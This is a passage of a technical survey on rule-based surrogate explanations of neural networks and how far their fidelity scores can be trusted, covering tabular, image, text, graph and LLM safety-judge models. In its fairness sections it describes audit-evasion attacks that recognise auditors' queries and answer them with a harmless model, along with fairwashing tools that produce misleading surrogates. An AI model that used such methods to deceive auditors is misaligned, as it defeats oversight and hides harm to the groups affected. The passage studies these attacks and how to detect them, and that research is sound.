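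With two classes, every disagreement counts towards $a$ or $b$, so $a + b$ equals one minus the fidelity. On MAGIC, the published averages are 86.3% accuracy for the network, 84.6% accuracy for ECLAIRE's rules, and 87.4% fidelity. This gives $a + b = 12.6\%$ and $a - b = -1.7\%$, so only the rules were right on about 5.5% of cases and only the network on about 7.2%. The rules therefore agreed with 92% of the network's correct answers but with only 60% of its mistakes. Random guessing would match 50% of the mistakes, so these rules reveal little about where the network goes wrong.

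### Faithful, but without the network's advantage

A surrogate can stay within the bound and still lose everything that made the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025) demonstrated this in *Faithful to What?* by approximating networks that predict numbers with linear surrogates, which add up weighted features. The paper measures both fidelity and predictive performance by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

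On medical insurance cost data, the surrogate matched the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67. An ordinary linear model trained on the true costs scored 0.78, so despite its high fidelity, the surrogate predicted costs less accurately than a model of the same form trained without the network.

This result is compatible with a bound like the one above, because the typical errors of the two models at worst add together. In units of the spread of the true costs, the network's typical error is $\sqrt{0.13} \approx 0.36$. The surrogate's typical distance from the network is about $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$, if the network's predictions are spread about as widely as the true costs. The surrogate's error could then be as large as 0.64, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.59. A fidelity of 0.92 therefore allows a drop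 in $R^2$ much larger than the network's lead of 0.09 over the plain linear model.

Rule sets can lose part of a network's accuracy advantage, as ECLAIRE's rules did on MB-ER despite a fidelity of 94.7%. Someone who chose the network for its extra accuracy may most want an explanation of the part the rules lose.

### What an average hides

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 95% of patients, and a tenth of the patients are over 80. If it agrees on every younger patient, its fidelity for the over-80s could be as low as 50%:

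$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 95\%$$

In general, for a subgroup that makes up a share $s$ of all inputs, the lowest possible fidelity is

$$1 - \frac{1 - \text{fidelity}}{s}$$

as long as $s$ is at least one minus the overall fidelity. With 95% overall, it is 75% for a fifth of patients and zero for a twentieth.

Such failures are likely when a method favours short rule sets. In the earlier column generation example, with both penalties at 2, a new rule with two terms added a penalty of 6, so it was worth adding only if it removed more than six errors. A rule that corrected errors on five elderly patients in a hundred would be left out. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for statistical models in general, where a single model fitted to everyone is biased toward a group that dominates the data.

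The obvious remedy is to report fidelity for each subgroup, but the estimates are imprecise when subgroups are small. In the breast cancer histology task, MB-HIST, each test set has 339 patients, and about 29 of them have the rarer type of tumour. If the rules agreed with the network on 15 of those 29, the 95% confidence interval for fidelity in this group would be about 34% to 69%.

### A rule that always answers "ductal"

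The histology task contains 1,547 ductal and 147 lobular tumours, according to Shams and colleagues, so always predicting ductal is right in 91.3% of cases. The rule sets extracted by REM-D, ECLAIRE and CGXplain scored only about 88% to 90% in both accuracy and fidelity.

The fidelity of always answering "ductal" is the share of tumours that the network calls ductal. The papers do not report this share, but if it equals the true share of ductal tumours, 91.3%, then always answering "ductal" has higher fidelity than any of these rule sets.

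The network may well predict "ductal" less often than that. It was wrong on 8.8% of cases, so it could have predicted "ductal" on anywhere from 82.5% of cases, if every error was a ductal tumour classified as lobular, to 99.9%, if it missed every lobular tumour. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained their network as Shams and colleagues did, giving the classes different weights, which normally makes a network predict the rare class more often.

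### What AUC adds

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, helps to narrow this range. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen lobular tumour a higher score for "lobular" than a randomly chosen ductal one, with ties counting half. A model that always gives the same answer produces only ties, so its AUC is 50%, however rare lobular tumours are. If a model gives only a class, its AUC is the average of the share of ductal tumours it recognises and the share of lobular tumours it recognises.

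The published AUCs seem to be of this second kind. On the XOR task, for example, the network's AUC equaled its accuracy (96.6%), as expected for an AUC computed from final answers when the classes are about equally common. If the published AUCs were computed this way, accuracy and AUC together determine both shares, which are shown in the last two columns of the table.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Fidelity | Ductal recognised | Lobular recognised |
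|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ductal" | 91.3% | 50% | see text | 100% | 0% |
| Network | 91.2% | 88.4% | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| C5.0, true labels | 89.7% | 63.5% | not measured | 95% | 32% |
| C5.0, network's answers | 87.9% | 72.5% | 89.3% | 91% | 54% |
| REM-D | 89.4% | 74.5% | 89.4% | 93% | 56% |
| ECLAIRE | 88.9% | 77.4% | 89.4% | 91% | 63% |

ECLAIRE was slightly less accurate than C5.0 trained on the true labels, but it recognised twice as many lobular tumours, a difference that accuracy barely reflects.

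The network's figures also imply that it classified about 85% of all tumours as ductal. Always answering "ductal" would then have a fidelity of about 85%, and ECLAIRE's 89.4% would be only about four points better.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues are wrong to infer from ECLAIRE's higher AUC that its rules are more faithful than those of the other methods, because this AUC measures how well the rules predict the true classes. An AUC for fidelity would have to use the network's predictions as the labels.

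### What Cohen's kappa adds

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement, which here is the fidelity. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that the network calls ductal, and $r$ the share that the rules call ductal. If the two gave these answers independently of each other, they would agree on a share $p_e$ of inputs:

$$p_e = qr + (1-q)(1-r) \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

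Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The constant answer always gets 0, because $r = 1$ makes both $p_o$ and $p_e$ equal to $q$.

For ECLAIRE on the histology task, kappa again depends on how often the network and the rules are assumed to predict "ductal". If both do so 91.3% of the time, chance agreement is 84.1% and kappa is only 0.33. If the network does so 85% of the time and the rules 87%, as their AUCs imply, kappa is 0.56. On XOR, where the classes are almost equally common, a similar fidelity of 91.4% gives a kappa of about 0.83.

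Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, use kappa to judge simple descriptions of pretrained networks for tables. They call a description faithful only if its kappa is at least 0.8, its probabilities correlate closely with the network's, its accuracy is within three points of the network's, and it survives an intervention that leaves only the parts of the network it names. To reach a kappa of 0.8 on the histology task, ECLAIRE's rules would need a fidelity of about 95%, or 97% under the less favourable assumption.

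### Unusual inputs

Test inputs normally come from the same source as the training data, so fidelity measured on them is little evidence of how well the rules match the network on inputs that are rare or absent in that data. The rules still assign a class to such inputs, because most rules lack several upper or lower limits on the features, and the default class covers any input that no rule matches.

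The small network outputs "infection" when twice the temperature plus a tenth of the heart rate exceeds 88. The rule "IF temperature > 39.0 AND heart rate > 100 THEN infection" is always true of this network. With "no infection" as the default, this rule could match the network on every patient in a test set and so have a fidelity of 100%. But for a patient with a temperature of 36.5 and a heart rate of 160, the network's sum is 73 + 16 = 89, so it outputs "infection", while the rules output "no infection". The fidelity score would not reflect this disagreement if the test set contained no similar patients.

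Eshbaugh tested such a change on California house prices, training a network and its linear surrogate only on data from the middle 80% of the income range. The table shows how both performed there and in the two groups left out. The last column is the surrogate's typical error minus the network's, so a negative number means the surrogate was more accurate.

| Income | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Network's error | Difference in error |
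|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | −0.086 |

For low incomes, fidelity collapsed, although the network predicted prices almost as well as before. For high incomes, fidelity stayed the same while the network's error nearly doubled, and the surrogate became the better model. A user who monitored only fidelity would have noticed the change for low incomes but not the network's increased error for high incomes.

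### Same answers, different features

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect fidelity does not show which features a model uses. In their example, two features are always equal, $x_1 = x_2$. The model outputs 1 if $x_2 \ge 0$, and the surrogate outputs 1 if $x_1 \ge 0$. Their outputs match on every input that can occur, so fidelity and kappa are both 1, even though the model uses $x_2$ and the surrogate uses $x_1$.

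The features do not have to be identical. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero and have a correlation of $\rho$, the two models agree on a share

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

of inputs. A correlation of 0.99 gives a fidelity of 95.5%, and a correlation of 0.9 still gives 86%.

If a network and its surrogate use different but correlated features, the difference matters once the features stop being correlated. Suppose the network uses the temperature from an ear thermometer, and the surrogate uses the temperature from an armpit thermometer. If the ear thermometer breaks, the network's answers become unreliable, but nobody could tell why from the rules. To discover the difference beforehand, someone would have to change one temperature while holding the other fixed, and a test set lacks such unusual inputs.

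### Comparing feature rankings

To detect such differences, Hemker and colleagues add a second score to fidelity, which they call feature alignment. It measures how similar the feature rankings for the rules and the network are, using rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the fraction of the top $d$ features that the two lists share. The number $p$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights decrease down the list. Identical lists score 1 if they are long enough.

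With $p = 0.5$, the overlap in first place has a weight of 0.5, the overlap in the top two has a weight of 0.25, and so on. Suppose two long lists are identical except that temperature and heart rate are swapped in first and second place. $A_1$ is 0 and all other overlaps are 1, so the score is 0.5. If the swap is between second and third place, only $A_2$ falls to 0.5, and the score is 0.875. With $p = 0.9$, the two scores would be 0.9 and 0.955, so the choice of $p$ strongly affects how serious a disagreement looks.

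CGX-dec scored 10% to 20% higher than ECLAIRE on this measure. However, the measure takes the network's feature ranking from averaged SHAP and LIME explanations, which are themselves approximations. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input. A high score therefore means that the rules agree with other approximations, and all of them could be wrong about the same feature.

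An attacker can also fool SHAP and LIME. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack in which a detector recognises an auditor's queries because they look unlike the training data. A harmless model answers those queries, while a discriminating model continues to make the real decisions. The SHAP and LIME explanations then make the system look fair. The attack works only because these methods rely on answers to unusual inputs, so the weakness matters even when nobody is attacking. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and tested a new measure, AXE, which always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. But AXE evaluates feature rankings, so it would not by itself show whether a rule set is right.

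### Rules that mislead their readers

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether faithful rules can make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features each. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to use prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender.

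The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. They made this "black box" a rule set too, so they could show it to people. They extracted three surrogates from it and randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model or one of the surrogates. They wanted to know whether the students would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
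|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All three surrogates had almost the same fidelity, but trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, even though the researchers had told the students that the rules showed correlations, not causes. With about ten people per group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 10% and 70% is much less likely to be.

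A surrogate can match the black box closely without using forbidden features such as race and gender whenever other features can substitute for them. Suppose a model without race and gender disagrees with the black box on 2% of defendants, and a short rule set disagrees with that model on 1%. The rule set then disagrees with the black box on at most 3% of defendants, which happens when the two groups don't overlap.

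Lakkaraju and Bastani chose the features deliberately, but a rule learner not designed to mislead could also pick a proxy feature by accident. They suggest letting users question the model in several ways, for example by asking for separate rules for each race. Only one of six other students who could do this trusted the model.

### Fairwashing

A company could use such a surrogate to defend an unfair model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name and built an algorithm for it, LaundryML. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often a model gives the favourable answer. LaundryML searches for rule lists with a low value of

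$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules, $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule, and $\beta$ sets how much fairness counts. It returns many rule lists, from which the company can pick the most convenient.

On census data about income, the original model favoured one gender by 13 percentage points. The best rule list agreed with it on 90.8% of people but showed a difference of only 5.8 points. Gender fell from second place to last among the features that influenced the answer. On data about reoffending, the difference between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which an attentive auditor might question.

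Rules that rarely disagree with the model can still hide a large difference in prediction rates between groups. If the rules disagree with the model on a share $d_A$ of one group and $d_B$ of the other, the difference can change by up to $d_A + d_B$. With an overall fidelity of 95%, the change can reach 10 percentage points for two groups of equal size. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, the change can reach 50 points, because all the disagreement can fall in that group and reduce fidelity there to 50%.

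The main experiments of 2019 used random forests as the original models. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) added deep networks, two more datasets and other definitions of fairness. Logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the original models still had fidelities above 92% on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit card defaults. The credit card result is less alarming than it looks, because the original models' differences between groups on that dataset were at most four points. But on the reoffending data, the rate at which the deep network predicted a new offence differed by 28 points between racial groups.

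These surrogates were about as faithful to the original model on people they had not been built for, and about as faithful to other models trained on the same task. An auditor therefore cannot expose them just by testing their fidelity on new people.

### Detecting a misleading surrogate

Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring how much unfairness varies across all high-fidelity surrogates. If it ranges from 2 to 25 points, a company could have chosen a surrogate with almost any figure in that range, so the one it presents is weak evidence of how unfair the model is. The range measures the opportunity for fairwashing, but doesn't show that anyone did it.

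Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, compare fidelity across subgroups. In their experiments, fidelity differed significantly more between subgroups for surrogates built to deceive than for those built honestly. Their test, FRAUD-Detect, also worked against an opponent who knew about it and tried to evade it.

Such a test has to consider the direction of the disagreements as well as their number. Suppose the rules differ from the model only in rejecting an additional 5% of all men and accepting an additional 5% of all women. Fidelity is 95% in both groups, yet the difference between their acceptance rates has changed by 10 percentage points. Surrogates built without intent to mislead can also have uneven fidelity, since a method that limits the number of rules tends to fit small groups poorly. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual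 Explanations* (2026) notes that some unevenness is unavoidable in any imperfect surrogate, and that detection cannot eliminate fairwashing.

An auditor who can query the model can measure this kind of unfairness without a surrogate, by submitting data for a representative set of people and counting the model's favourable answers in each group. This fails if the company answers the auditor with a different model from the one it uses. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem. Cryptographic proofs could guarantee that the answers come from the real model, but they need the company's cooperation and are not yet widely used.

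## Rules for images, text and graphs

The rule "IF temperature > 39.0 THEN infection" is easy to read because readers know what temperature means. A network for images instead receives thousands of brightness values, and a network for text receives a sequence of words. To explain such a network with rules, researchers first need meaningful conditions, such as "the picture shows ears" or "the request is about weapons". They have taken these from the network's hidden units, from concepts that a language model proposes, and from logical statements about graphs. With each source, a rule can match the network's behavior even though the name of its condition is wrong, a risk that hardly exists with tabular data.

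### Thresholds on pixels

A scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and a rule about it might start with "IF pixel 406 > 0.5 AND pixel 210 ≤ 0.2". A reader could not tell which digit this describes. Shifting the digit two pixels to the right could also change both values. Word positions have the same problem, since "sad" is the third word of "I am sad today" but the fourth of "Today I am sad". In a graph, a node's neighbours have no fixed order, so a condition on "the third neighbour" has no meaning.

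Keeping the rule set short does not make pixel rules easier to interpret. In the DeepRED experiments, a baseline with eight terms agreed with the digit network on 94% of images, but a reader cannot work out from eight pixel thresholds what visual pattern the network treats as a "one".

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) presents a way to extract pixel rules from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The method adds a fixed layer directly after the input that rounds every pixel to one of a limited number of steps. With 50 steps, for example, a pixel with an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 50 has steps that are 10 apart. If the pixels of two images all round to the same steps, the rest of the network receives the same input for both, so the network's decision boundary consists entirely of the sides of boxes. Threshold rules could therefore match this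 network exactly, though it might take an enormous number of them. The rules describe the network with the extra layer, which may classify images differently from a network without it.

Fidex explains a single image with a rule. It starts with an empty premise and repeatedly adds the threshold that raises fidelity the most. FidexGlo builds a global rule set from such rules. An older algorithm for this kind of network needed time proportional to the fourth power of the number of features, which is about 380 billion for 784 features.

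*Fidex and FidexGlo* argues for rules over heat maps, which highlight the areas of an image that most influenced the answer. A heat map for skin cancer highlights the mole whether or not the network answers "melanoma", so it does not show why the network gave one answer rather than the other. A rule predicts the network's answer for new images, so anyone can test whether the rule is right. But a dermatologist would still not learn from a rule's pixel thresholds which features of the mole led to the answer.

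### Hidden units as conditions

A trained network has already turned pixels into something more useful, since units in its later layers often respond to parts of objects wherever they appear. The method in *NEUROLOGIC* uses these units as its vocabulary:

1. For each class, it selects the hidden units that contribute most to the network's answer.
2. It gives each unit the threshold that best separates images of the class from all others. "Activation above the threshold" is now a yes/no condition.
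3. It records which conditions hold for each training image of the class. Every pattern that occurs becomes a premise.
4. It looks for the image regions that switch each condition on, and a person gives the condition a name.

The largest test used ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With 15 conditions per class, 32,768 patterns are possible, but only 236 occurred per class on average, which still makes about 236,000 rules in total. The rules classified 71.3% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the network. *NEUROLOGIC* doesn't report fidelity for this test, and based on these accuracies it could be anywhere from 47% to 95%.

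The conditions are activations just before the output layer, so the rules describe only the network's last step. Checking whether a condition holds requires running nearly the whole network.

Two of the named rules are:

- IF nose AND ears AND legs THEN English springer
- IF tyres AND truck body AND truck head THEN garbage truck

The first holds for all 892 images of English springers (a breed of dog) and the second for 779 of 904 garbage trucks. These figures show how many images of the class satisfy the premise, not how many images of other classes do. The first rule, read literally, would classify every beagle as an English springer. The hidden units may well respond differently to the two breeds, but the names "nose", "ears" and "legs" don't capture that difference.

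In a smaller test on handwritten digits, *NEUROLOGIC* also translated the conditions back into pixels. The network had four layers of 256 units. Some units responded to whole digits, including one for a left-leaning 1 and another for a right-leaning 1, and others responded to the upper or lower half of a 5. Each translated condition requires a minimum number of bright pixels where the unit has large weights, much like an m-of-n condition. The rules classified 89.4% of test images correctly with hidden units as conditions and 83.4% with pixel conditions, compared with 97.6% for the network. The rules were hardly readable in either form because each digit had more than 1,600 of them.

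The method also works on tabular data, where C5.0 translates the hidden conditions into input features. On XOR, MB-ER and MAGIC, its fidelity was between 90% and 93%, slightly below CGXplain's, but it was much faster (six seconds against almost eight minutes on MB-ER). Its rules on MB-HIST are about half as long as CGXplain's, with an average of 2.7 terms against about 5.3. *NEUROLOGIC* gives 27.8 for CGXplain, which would make the reduction tenfold, but that is the total for the whole rule set, from which the average of 5.3 is calculated.

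### From hidden units to words

For text, *NEUROLOGIC* used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and 66 million parameters that labels Twitter posts as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. It ranks units by their purity for a class, which for a threshold $t$ is

$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{\text{posts of the class with activation} \ge t}{\text{all posts of the class}} + \frac{\text{other posts with activation} < t}{\text{all other posts}}$$

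A unit that is above its threshold for 90 of 100 sad posts and 45 of 900 others has a purity of 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85. A perfect detector scores 2, and a useless one scores 1. The method starts with the 15 purest units per class, and a tree learner then reduces the rules to about five conditions each.

The method finds which words a condition depends on by hiding one word of a post and checking whether the rule's premise becomes false. The table shows these words by layer for the most important rule for sadness.

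| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Number of rules | Words with the most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 | the, I, of |
| 2 | 43.7% | 226 | I, user, a |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 | it, you, so |
| 4 | 66.9% | 245 | sad, in, the |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 | sad, depression, me |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 | sad, lost, depression |

The network and the rules from its last layer were each right on 80.6% of posts. The rules also have conditions that make sense to a reader, such as the typical one that "sad" appears near the end of the post.

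The rules seem to lose much of this accuracy when words replace the hidden units. The word-based rules for sadness had an $F_1$ score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for EmoLex, a standard dictionary of emotional words, but a network that is right on four posts in five probably scores far higher. The list "sad, lost, depression" therefore only partly describes what the hidden units detect.

### Concepts for language model judges

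Developers increasingly use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extract rules from such judges without using their hidden layers. A second language model supplies the vocabulary. One request in their examples asks how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, which the judge wrongly calls harmful. The method explains this answer in three steps:

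1. The second model writes down reasons for "harmful" and for "harmless" and condenses them into short concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that most influenced the judge. Here "cut off" counts towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" towards "harmless".
3. A language model removes every concept that these words do not support.

The resulting explanation is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry". To get global rules, the method groups similar concepts from many explanations and has a language model propose a common label for each group. A separate program estimates how likely each concept is to imply the label. The method keeps the label that fits the most concepts, merges those concepts, and repeats.

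Oddly, a final rule with a DESPITE part applies only if its main concept and at least one of the opposing concepts are present. A rule of the form "violence DESPITE fictional setting" therefore doesn't apply to a violent request without any mitigating context, and another rule has to cover it.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the method on two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. The baseline, GELPE, learns a decision tree from influential words. The table shows how often each set of rules agreed with the judge.

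| Dataset | Granite Guardian, concepts | Granite Guardian, words | LlamaGuard, concepts | LlamaGuard, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

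The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because those datasets consist of harmful requests, so a surrogate that always answers "harmful" would agree with any competent judge almost every time. On the other datasets, the concept rules were clearly better than the word rules for Granite Guardian (except on BeaverTails) but not for LlamaGuard.

Another experiment shows how weak some of these results are. When Gajcin and colleagues left out the check on labels, the rules agreed with LlamaGuard on 73% of OpenAIMod, but their $F_1$ score was zero, so they flagged none of the requests that LlamaGuard flagged. Always answering "harmless" would have matched LlamaGuard at least as often, and more often than the full method, which reached 57%. Results also varied between runs, with the full method agreeing with Granite Guardian on 83% of OpenAIMod in the main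 experiment and 74% in this one.

The rules' answers hardly changed when Gajcin and colleagues reworded requests or surrounded them with unrelated text. They count this robustness as a strength, but it can be a defect in a surrogate. Unrelated text lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy on OpenAIMod by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by four. The two had been about equally accurate before, so they must now have disagreed on roughly a third of the requests. A user would want to know that unrelated text could mislead the judge, but could not have learned this from the rules.

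### Conditions on graph nodes

A graph network can classify scientific papers by topic, using the words in each paper and in the papers linked to it by citations. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) builds global rules for a simple graph network that scores each topic with a weighted sum of these words. The method first explains each paper's classification separately and then generalises these explanations into rules.

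Each occurrence of a word adds some amount $\delta$ to the lead of the predicted topic over a rival topic. A set $S$ of occurrences is a sufficient explanation if the lead cannot become negative, whichever of the other words disappear:

$$\sum_{S} \delta + \sum_{\text{not in } S} \min(0, \delta) \ge 0$$

Suppose four occurrences add 5, 3, 1 and −2, and the algorithm tries to remove them one at a time, starting with the largest. It can remove the 5, because the lead is still at least 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. It must keep the 3, because removing that as well would leave 1 − 2 = −1. It can remove the other two, because the lead is still at least 3 − 2 = 1. The explanation is then the single word that adds 3. If the algorithm had started with the small contributions, it would have ended with the word that adds 5. Both explanations are correct, and which one the algorithm finds depends only on the order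 of removal.

To generalise, the method replaces each neighbour's identity with its distance, so a condition has the form "word $j$ appears in the explanation, in a paper $k$ citations away". A decision tree then learns to predict the network's outputs from these conditions.

On Cora, a citation dataset of 2,708 papers, the method's 77 rules agreed with the network on 90.7% of test papers. LogicXGNN, an earlier method that uses hidden activations and the shape of a node's neighbourhood, reached 78.6% with 318 rules. On Citeseer, another citation dataset, the new method reached 83.5% with 72 rules and LogicXGNN 76.6% with 445. The new rules are still long, with eight or nine conditions on average, but the ten that apply to the most papers cover 80% of Cora.

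The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the conditions in its rules depend on the network's answer. The algorithm explains the topic the network has already chosen and keeps words that support it, so the tree can partly infer the answer from which words were kept. Applying the rules to a new paper requires running the network first, so the 90.7% measures how well the rules summarise existing explanations more than how well they predict the network.

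One condition in the most widely applicable rule for an artificial graph of 700 nodes is easy to misread. The graph has a random base with small house-shaped groups attached. The rule assigns a node to the base if the node's explanation includes its own high number of links and does not include a neighbour with exactly two links. Cavalcante and Rocha read the second condition as "no neighbour has two links". But such a neighbour may exist, and the algorithm may have left it out of the explanation as unnecessary.

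### When the name is wrong

Fidelity does not detect such errors, because its calculation uses the conditions and not their names. *NEUROLOGIC* describes hidden unit 1196 of ResNet50 as responding to the surroundings of a garbage truck, such as the road and roadside buildings, in one passage and to the body of the truck in another. If the garbage truck rule labels this unit "truck body", the correct reading might be "tyres AND street AND truck head". The rule would cover the same 779 images under either name. But a reader who saw "truck body" would expect the network to recognise a garbage truck in an empty field, while one who saw "street" might doubt it.

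Such errors add up within a rule, much as they do between layers. If five names each fit their conditions on 95% of inputs and the errors are independent, all five fit on only about 77% of inputs. A reader who applies the rule by its names may match the network far less often than the published fidelity suggests. A fairer test would have people or a separate model judge each named condition from the raw input, and compare the rule's answers with the network's. The drop from 89.4% to 83.4% on handwritten digits gives an idea of the possible loss, although that test measured accuracy and used pixel patterns instead of names.

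### Does a unit have one meaning?

A unit's name is most likely to fail when the unit responds to unrelated things. In a well-known example, a unit in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded from such cases that single units were unsuitable for explanations, and trained additional models to separate the mixed concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this conclusion was largely mistaken. He counted each unit's positive and negative activations separately in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimated that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and stresses that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included.

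That second point matters for rules because their conditions are thresholds on activations. One of his units responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If the threshold is high, "Titanic" is a good name for the condition. If it is low, the name is too narrow, because the condition also covers other voyages and steam engines. A rule learner chooses thresholds to predict the network's answer, so it may well pick one that the name doesn't fit.

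Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested names more directly. AI agents wrote descriptions of units in a newer Qwen model, and another model used them to predict whether a unit would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison because random text is usually unrelated to the description. Even 95% may be too low for a rule's condition if the unit rarely fires. Suppose a unit fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the predictions are wrong for 5% of those 100 and 5% of the rest. They would correctly identify 95 passages but also include 495 in which the unit doesn't fire, so only 16% of the predicted firings would be correct.

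A unit's effect can also differ from what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit that makes a Llama model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the unit fires does not mention John. By looking at effects, Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This makes it easier to name what a unit contributes. It helps less with rules, because a rule's premise specifies when a unit is active, and the "John" unit is active for both hacking tools and scripture.

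Some researchers are not convinced by the broader claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

### How far the methods reach with language models

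Blum and colleagues and Ozaki and colleagues had already extracted rules from language models through queries, though without using hidden layers, when *NEUROLOGIC* claimed to be the first method to extract global rules from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Its claim is therefore too strong. The judges that Gajcin and colleagues studied have five and eight billion parameters, many more than DistilBERT. But all these models choose between a few possible answers. None of these methods produces rules for how a chatbot chooses each word fragment from a vocabulary of many thousands.

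Single units could provide rule conditions for narrower tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked units by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A rule built from such units would at least not depend on exact wording.

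Rules for a whole language model would need a very large number of conditions. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92% of activations in their model while raising its prediction error by only 2.9%. The remaining 8% is still 320 units per layer for every word fragment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to this work, applied the same limit to 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

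## Whether rule sets help people understand a model

Hemker and colleagues write that rule-based surrogates allow "humans to easily understand deep learning models". Like Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, they measure this by counting rules and terms, not by testing readers. Experiments with people support the narrower claim that most readers can work out the answer of a short rule set by hand. Readers do worse when asked what would change that answer, and there is little evidence that seeing rules leads people to better decisions.

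### What readers might do with rules

A rule set can serve one purpose well and another badly. The three rules for the invented patients show why:

1. IF temperature > 39.0 THEN infection
2. IF heart rate > 100 AND temperature > 38.0 THEN infection
3. IF heart rate ≤ 120 AND temperature ≤ 39.5 THEN no infection

As before, the majority decides, and a patient who satisfies no premise gets "no infection".

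The easiest use of a rule set is predicting the answer by hand, because each term compares one measurement with one number. In an ordered list, the reader can stop at the first rule that holds. Under majority voting, the reader has to check every rule and count the votes, which is quick with three rules but impractical with the 396 that ECLAIRE needed on MAGIC.

The rule premise that a case satisfies can also serve as the reason for the decision, but this works less well when rules overlap. The patient with a temperature of 39.2 and a heart rate of 110 satisfies the losing rule as well as the two winning ones. When a patient gets the default class, the only reason is that no rule applied.

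In a list, the rule that decides a case may also name features that make no difference. *No silver bullet* gives an example with five yes/no features, where the list assigns class 1 whenever the first two are true. One rule assigns class 1 if all five are true, so a reader might think that all five matter. If the first two are true and any of the others is false, another rule assigns class 1. The reader has to combine several rules to discover that the first two features are enough.

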